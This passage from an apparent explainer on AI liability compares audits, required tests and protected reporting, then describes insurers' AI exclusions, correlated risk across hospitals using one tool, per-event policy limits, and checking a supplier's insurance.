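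**Independent audits** give the developer less control over what is examined. But an auditor that the developer selects and pays may learn to search less thoroughly for problems, so a regulator should at least approve the auditors and check some of their work.

Required tests seem the best starting point for known dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, because people already know what to look for. Protected reporting suits surprises and near misses, which no list of required tests could cover.

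### What insurers require and exclude

Insurers can make these precautions a condition of cover, or they can exclude AI and leave a company with a liability it can't pay. Some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some management and professional liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

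Shared faults are a particular worry for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers fifty hospitals, each with a 2% chance of a $1m AI claim in a given year. It expects to pay $1m a year on average. If the hospitals use different tools that fail independently, the chance of more than five claims in a year is less than one in 1,000. If they all use the same tool and any fault affects them all, the average is still $1m, but each year there is a 2% chance that the insurer must pay $50m.

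The insurer's payout then depends on the wording of the policy. Under a limit of $5m per event, the insurer owes $5m if the fault counts as one event, but could owe the full $50m if each hospital's claim counts as a separate event. Clyde & Co expects disputes over this question and suggests that companies may need separate AI insurance or AI-specific additions to their existing policies.

Clyde & Co also thinks that evidence of testing, human oversight and other controls may become more important when insurers decide whom to cover and how much to charge. That would be a useful incentive, because a hospital would save money by validating its tools if the discount on its premium exceeded the cost of validation. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to influence how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose.

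Before it relies on an AI system, a deployer should read its own insurance policy and ask for proof of its supplier's insurance. If the supplier is a start-up with $50,000 in the bank and a policy that excludes AI, its indemnity is worth at most $50,000.
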